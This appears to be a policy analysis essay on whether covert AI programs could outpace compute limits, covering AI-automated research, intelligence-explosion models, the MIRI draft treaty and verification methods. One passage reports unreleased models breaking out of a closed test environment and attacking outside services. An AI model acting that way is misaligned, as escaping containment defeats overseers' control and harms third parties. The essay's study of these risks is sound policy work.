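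Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) repeats a caveat from OpenAI's report that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training staff credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

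It is harder to tell whether all this has made AI progress faster. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its investigation. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more.

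METR's range is 1.3x to 3x, so a sustained doubling is plausible but not established. The acceleration is also much clearer in data that include Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would matter most for judging a program with few chips.

### Is progress already feeding on itself?

A one-time doubling of pace is different from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement without any more chips or people. A covert program with a fixed stock of chips would depend on an acceleration of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a condition for it, which in words is:

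(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both grow 3x a year, so the return is 1. It estimates the last factor at 6.5, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

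The paper estimates the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The staff's answer is an overestimate, according to the paper, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

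The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If that rate is 10x a year and research effort still grows 3x, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The paper also predicts that each additional point will add more to research as models improve. Progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the margin isn't wide.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a simulation and reaches a similarly uncertain result. With chips and staff held fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of runs. The share is 0% among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The simulation leaves out the compute that experiments need, so 49% may be too high for a program short of chips.

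### A research staff that runs on chips

Secrecy limits how many researchers a program can hire, and AI can replace some of them. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. The median answer to a separate question about compute was 30%. If the headcount figure is taken literally, a covert program that would otherwise need 1,000 researchers could manage with 600, and 400 fewer people would know its secret. That would help the program but not transform it, and a program with older agents would save less.

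More capable models could greatly change the numbers. At ten chips per copy, half of the hidden chips in the Plan A scenario could run 25,000 copies around the clock, and a state could hardly recruit that many AI researchers in secret. But the copies would also be a security risk. IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services. If a covert program's agents did the same, they might expose it.

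Open developers could run five million copies with the same share of their research chips. Automation would also make chips more important to the covert program. While people do the research, a program can make up for some missing chips by hiring more researchers. Once AI does the research, having fewer chips also means having fewer researchers, and each chip that runs a copy can't be used for experiments.

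### Forethought's model of a software-only acceleration

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. Each human researcher gives way to 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed, nobody pauses the work to check it, and all further progress comes from software, which includes data as well as algorithms. With Forethought's median values, the growth rate of software is proportional to:

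L^0.3 × C^0.3 × S^(−0.25)

Here L is research labor, C is compute for experiments, and S is the level of software. The exponents of 0.3 mean that doubling either labor or compute speeds up research by only 23%, partly because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The negative exponent means that improvements get harder to find. But better software makes AI labor more plentiful, so L rises in proportion to S. At the median values, the extra labor slightly outweighs the growing difficulty, and progress speeds up.

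Forethought ran the model many times with different values. The initial jump in the pace of software progress ranged from 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x. Software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching fundamental limits, though Forethought admits this range involves a lot of guesswork.

In about 60% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress in one year or less. In about 20%, it produced at least ten. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, with half coming from software and half from added compute, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. Both percentages assume that a company has already automated its research, and Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers.

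The assumption of fixed compute fits a covert program better than it fits open developers, who would keep buying chips. But the estimate of the initial jump is based on a leading company's chip supply, and a covert program would start with far fewer copies of the AI.

### Would experiments hold the copies back?

If AI research depends mainly on experiments, thousands of extra AI researchers could be left waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* offers the strongest published evidence for this bottleneck, although its two models give conflicting results. It examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024.

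Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted toward it. This suggests they could replace labor with compute. The baseline model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where a value above 1 means compute and labor are substitutes.

But an experiment may be informative only if it is nearly as large as the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without large experiments. When the paper counts experiments of this size instead of raw compute, the elasticity of substitution between experiments and research labor is about zero, which makes them strict complements.

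Both estimates come from only 27 observations and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If this ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, according to the paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different figure: 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments.

Even if the second model is right, a covert program might not run short of experiments. The model counts how many experiments a developer can do at close to the size of its own largest training run. A covert program with a two-hundredth of an open developer's compute, both for experiments and for its largest training run, could do as many of these experiments as the open developer. It could keep improving methods for its own scale, as Barnett's catalogue of discoveries that needed little compute also suggests, but it couldn't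 test methods that work only at a much larger scale.

Other evidence suggests that researchers can get by with less compute. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. Better judgment about which experiments to run could make a small amount of compute go further. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this skill by giving AI models and human experts the same research problems and compute budgets, then measuring how efficiently their experiments use the compute. However, the open side gets the same benefit if it has the same model.

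### Two programs with the same model

Suppose a covert program and an open developer both have an AI that can do all of their research, but the open developer has 200 times as much compute. Before automation, algorithms improve 10x a year. With AI researchers, the open developer advances eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate. This example holds each side's pace constant and leaves out the larger models the open developer could train.

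If the pace of research is proportional to compute, the covert program's research is 200 times slower. If pace scales with compute to the power of 0.3, Forethought's exponent, it is 4.9 times slower. The 0.3 exponent assumes that both sides have equally many AI researchers and differ only in compute for experiments. A program with fewer chips would also run fewer copies of its AI researchers, which raises the combined exponent to 0.6. The last column shows how long the program's own research would take to make up for a 200-fold shortage of training compute.

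| How pace depends on compute | Slowdown | Old-style progress in the first year | Lag after one year | Time to offset the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionally | 200-fold | 2 weeks' worth | 11.9 months | 58 years |
| Exponent of 0.6 | 24-fold | 4 months' worth | 11.5 months | 6.9 years |
| Exponent of 0.3 | 4.9-fold | 20 months' worth | 9.6 months | 1.4 years |

After a year, the lag is 10 to 12 months in every row. Before automation, a lag that long would have represented less than a year of progress in methods, but here it represents six to eight years.

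The last column varies much more, and it matters more if an agreement has frozen open development. The middle row is the most consistent reading of Forethought's model for a program short of chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate, a sixfold slowdown for each tenfold cut in compute, falls between the top two rows. The bottom row is the dangerous case, because a hidden program would progress faster on its own than the whole field did earlier.

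### Why the starting date matters

The AI Futures Project warns that covert programs are much more worrying if limits begin after AI can automate coding, because a program may then start with a copy of that AI. In the Plan A scenario, limits start a year before that point. One of its authors thinks that timing would look very good on this problem, though starting earlier would be better.

Forethought's exponents give a rough idea of how much such a head start would help. A program with a two-hundredth of the field's compute, a tenth of its human researchers and no AI help would make about a tenth of a year's progress each year, so it would need more than 22 years to make up for its shortage of compute. It would need seven years if it had AI researchers like those in the example above.

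A late start has one advantage, since a covert program would inherit any earlier discoveries that had been published or stolen. But Forethought notes that by the time AI can fully automate research, earlier systems will already have made many of the easiest discoveries. The covert program would then find further improvements harder to make, so a late start still seems worse overall.

IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while in a simple METR forecast, AI automates more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. Covert programs could get useful agents sooner from open-weight models. If these models continue to trail closed ones by four to eight months, then by the middle of 2027 anyone could download agents comparable to OpenAI's October 2026 agents, and keep them even after a later agreement.

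## How long can a limit on compute hold?

If algorithms keep improving at recent rates, a fixed limit on training compute would probably lose most of its effect within three to six years. It could stay effective for nine years or more if governments also stopped most AI research, but research is much harder to police than chips. Other remedies would also keep the limit effective for longer, though some create new dangers.

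### A draft agreement to ban large training runs

Proposals to limit AI often target compute because it is easier to control than algorithms or data. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue that governments can detect chips, keep people from getting them, and count them.

MIRI researchers have turned this idea into treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit their code and data in advance and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

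Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. Their ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025. They didn't expect models below that limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin for later improvements.

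A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The coalition couldn't stop people from using these models, but it could stop large modifications.

The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Reaching it takes about a week on 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Models trained with that much compute have so far been harmless. The coalition could also monitor somewhat larger runs to see how much algorithms were improving despite its restrictions.

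The draft requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. The largest unmonitored cluster allowed would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP using fast, low-precision arithmetic, or five years at a slower rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but worry that without them, steady progress would make ever smaller clusters dangerous. Progress can also jump with little warning, as it did with the transformer. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip limits wouldn't stop it. Their draft also restricts work on distributed training and more efficient chips, because both would make covert programs easier to hide.

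### How quickly the thresholds lose their force

If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year, the coalition can hold capability constant only by lowering the ban to 10²⁴/aᵗ after *t* years. The ban would reach today's monitoring line of 10²² FLOP when aᵗ = 100, which gives:

t = ln 100 / ln a

If the coalition instead left the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, legal runs would eventually match what a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, can achieve today. That would happen once algorithms were 500 times as efficient as they are now (aᵗ = 500).

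| Algorithmic progress | Years until the ban must start at 10²² FLOP | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches a 5 × 10²⁶ run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 10x a year (central estimate for catch-up) | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3x a year (the draft's assumption) | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 2x a year (strong team working alone, after a 10x field) | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 1.4x a year (strong team working alone, after a 3x field) | 14 | 18 |

The draft's assumption of 3x a year comes from the study of language models up to 2023. Scher separately forecasts catch-up progress of 20x, which would cut the times to 1.5 and 2.1 years. Even at 3x, the draft's safety margin is small, because one year of progress would let a legal run match DeepSeek-V3.

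The last column refers to what an efficient developer could do today with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Legal runs could match Grok 4 itself much sooner, because Kimi K2.5 has already scored slightly higher than it with only 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Getting the same result with 10²⁴ FLOP would take another 1.6 years of progress at 3x a year, or nine months at 10x.

### When a dangerous run becomes too small to find

A ban also depends on whether inspectors can find violations. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

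A hidden site with 100 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 290 days, so inspectors might miss some violations of the ban from the beginning. The draft's limit can still work as long as dangerous models need far more compute than the ban allows, but it fails once a dangerous run needs no more chips than inspectors are likely to overlook.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The next table uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as an example and shows when a hidden site could match that in a one-year run.

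| Hidden H100s | FLOP in one year | Years until it matches 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, at 3x | At 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 | 3.4 |

If the dangerous level were 100 times higher, each time in the table would be 4.2 years longer at 3x and two years longer at 10x. These times are for a covert program with only one site. Several sites training together would shorten them.

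Existing verification plans may not cover sites this small. Baker and colleagues leave small projects out of their proposals, partly to avoid intruding on them. Near the bottom of the range their proposals do cover, 2,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the threshold for the MIRI ban.

### Lowering the thresholds

The most direct remedy is to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

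A schedule for lowering the limit, written into the agreement, would avoid repeated negotiations, but negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress. If they planned for 3x a year and the true rate was 10x, legal runs after three years would have 37 times the effective compute they intended. If they guessed too high, they would ban harmless work.

The coalition would have trouble measuring the rate from the runs it monitors, because the draft allows these runs to use only methods on an approved list. If developers complied, their models would show little progress, even while a covert program was improving its own methods.

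The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, the limit would drop from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, and at 10x a year it would do so in 14 months. Consumer computers would eventually need monitoring too, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. So lowering the threshold can't preserve a limit for long unless something also slows algorithmic progress.

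### Restricting algorithmic research

A research ban would make every compute threshold last longer. Suppose a covert program had been making half the progress, on a log scale, of a field that cuts compute needs 10-fold a year, and the ban reduced it to what a strong team could discover alone. Its compute needs would then take 6.6 years to fall 100-fold, instead of four. Limits on chips can't replace the ban, since Barnett found that strict compute caps would have blocked only about half of the past algorithmic improvements he examined.

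Scher and colleagues think the ban is verifiable because few people can do AI research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum and protection from retaliation.

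This might expose a large program, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. The people to watch also far outnumber the leading companies' staff. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

Interviews also become less useful as AI takes over research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much. Anthropic now says that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. A state with a similar model could do its research with fewer people who might talk to inspectors. The coalition would therefore have to monitor how members run AI as well as how they train it, and Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive.

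The restrictions on research would do considerable harm to science. Members would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The draft exempts specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, but a better training method for a medical model might also improve a general one. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. American courts have never settled whether this default is constitutional.

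*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects, as the AI Futures Project does, that secrecy would keep the public from understanding AI. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks sudden improvements that work with little compute are rare. That weakens the case for a ban aimed at breakthroughs, but not the case for restricting steady progress, which is enough to make a fixed compute threshold ineffective within a few years.

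### Letting capability grow through compute

Plan A instead lets capability grow mainly through added chips, which don't spread to covert programs the way algorithms do. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If the share used for research stayed the same, R for a covert program with 500,000 H100-equivalents would rise from 200 to roughly 20,000 by 2033 and 2 million by 2040.

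The drawback is a very large stock of chips that somebody could turn to forbidden research. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. He calculates that one starting in 2033 would be 25 times faster and one starting in 2040 about 600 times faster, so a year of progress might take less than a day. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement forbids them to use, and anyone breaking the agreement could adopt all of them at once.

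These speeds are probably too high. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed amount of time. More chips won't speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. The exponents in Forethought's earlier model also give lower figures. If the added chips ran both AI researchers and experiments, progress would be 16 times faster in 2033 and 250 times faster in 2040. If they helped only with experiments, it would be four times faster in 2033 and 16 times faster in 2040. Even a 16-fold increase would compress a year of progress into about three weeks, which leaves little time for diplomacy.

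The AI Futures Project's main answer to this danger is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permission. China's data centers would be in Canada, under the same kind of American control. If either country cheated, the other could disable the cheater's chips before it gained an advantage.

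Davidson doubts that this would work. A government might need several days to detect a violation and respond, and by then the violator could have copied its new models elsewhere. He worries most that the victim wouldn't carry out the threat. If China destroyed American data centers, it would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy. A government that no longer feared misaligned AI might also prefer to race.

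His alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but few would agree to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. The AI Futures Project accepts that limiting mainly compute would reduce the danger and be easier to enforce.

However, a covert program could obtain the improved algorithms. To counter this, Forethought suggests better security and favoring algorithms that only work at large scale or on specialized chips. Slower progress would also keep the program behind for longer. If every improvement leaked immediately, a program with an R of 200 would stay 2.3 years behind at 10x progress a year, but 7.6 years behind at 2x.

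Davidson also acknowledges that growth through compute may be safer, because developers could use large models whose written reasoning people can follow instead of smaller models that reason in a form people can't read. He is unsure which approach is better overall but leans toward starting with software.

### Shrinking the world's stock of chips

Governments could reduce the available compute by destroying chips or closing the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others time to intervene. A participant in the debate over Plan A thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years, even if algorithmic research continued at a slower pace.

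Such a policy would sacrifice many useful AI services and cause large losses for the companies that own and make chips. The MIRI draft therefore keeps existing chips under supervision and allows the coalition to cap annual production, so that members can replace old chips without building up a large reserve. In Gan's model, where both sides keep adding compute, cooperation breaks down after month 18.9 of a pause. A production cap might therefore prolong an agreement even if nobody destroyed any chips.

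The main objection to destroying declared chips is that it makes hidden ones more important. If governments eliminated 90% of the open research stock in the Plan A scenario but missed the covert program, the scenario's R would fall from 200 to 20. If they eliminated 99%, it would fall to 2. One of the scenario's authors thinks 100,000 hidden chips would give a covert program little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might give it one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. That world would have fewer open AI systems to defend against whatever the program built.

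A hidden stock of chips would still shrink as chips failed and no factory replaced them. The program would then depend heavily on improvements in its algorithms.

Davidson's concern and this objection apply to different kinds of cheating. A large declared stock makes an open breach more dangerous, because a country can redirect chips it already has, while a small declared stock makes a secret program more dangerous. In the first few years, an open breach is probably the greater threat, because under Gan's equation a country with growing data centers advances much faster than a program with a hidden stock. If the freeze lasts decades, a covert program has time to become a serious threat, particularly if it can replace its chips.

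Governments could reduce both risks by capping production before the declared stock grows much larger and searching hard for hidden chips before destroying any declared ones. They would also need to supervise the destruction. The MIRI draft counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify that its owner has destroyed it, which prevents a state from reporting chips as scrap and diverting them.

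### Finding smaller sites

Better detection would delay the point at which dangerous runs become too small to find. If inspectors could find sites a tenth as large as before, they would gain 2.1 years at 3x progress a year, or one year at 10x. To gain the same amount of time again, they would have to find sites ten times smaller still.

Within a country, police could examine sales records, question data center technicians and require owners to report their chips. The MIRI draft would give members 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. A police search works poorly if the government is running the covert program, since the government would control the search.

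Foreign inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the United States and China both consented, and at most 20 times a year in any country. If the covert program in the Plan A scenario divided its chips among 100 clusters of 5,000, inspectors would need five years to visit them all, even if every tip were correct. But finding one cluster might expose the program, so good intelligence matters more than the number of visits.

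Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement. Three use hardware: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The hardware methods need much more research, and devices attached to declared chips can't detect chips that inspectors haven't found. The personnel methods could start quickly. But whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a site with 100 chips needs far fewer accomplices than one with 10,000.

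Monitoring also creates risks for countries that comply, since inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets and governments might abuse the information. For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart suggest a less intrusive measure, which is to slow the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can run models but can't efficiently train one together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the owner's code. This would let them put more effort into hidden sites, but it would not help them find any.

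### Using the limit to buy time

If no remedy is permanent, governments can treat a compute limit as temporary and decide in advance how to use the time it gives them. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A this way, as using the decade before superintelligence to solve alignment (making AI reliably pursue what people intend) and to spread the technology's power widely.

Governments could also use the time to work on verification. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with built-in controls could take two to five years to develop, if the controls have to resist a competent state that fears getting caught. Installing the controls on existing chips might take another one or two years. If algorithms improve 3x a year, that work could be finished about when a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches a run of 5 × 10²⁶ today. At 10x a year, it would probably be late unless governments also slowed algorithmic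 research. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about the longer term, and expects that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring could make governments very confident that no covert program existed.

A fixed end date would encourage countries to prepare for the race that might follow, and technical problems might not be solved on schedule. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would end the limit only when conditions were met, including years of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse. Meeting them could take decades, far longer than a fixed threshold would remain effective at recent rates of progress. They acknowledge that leaders might eventually have to choose between keeping the agreement, at the risk that a covert program builds superintelligence, and abandoning it to build superintelligence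 themselves.
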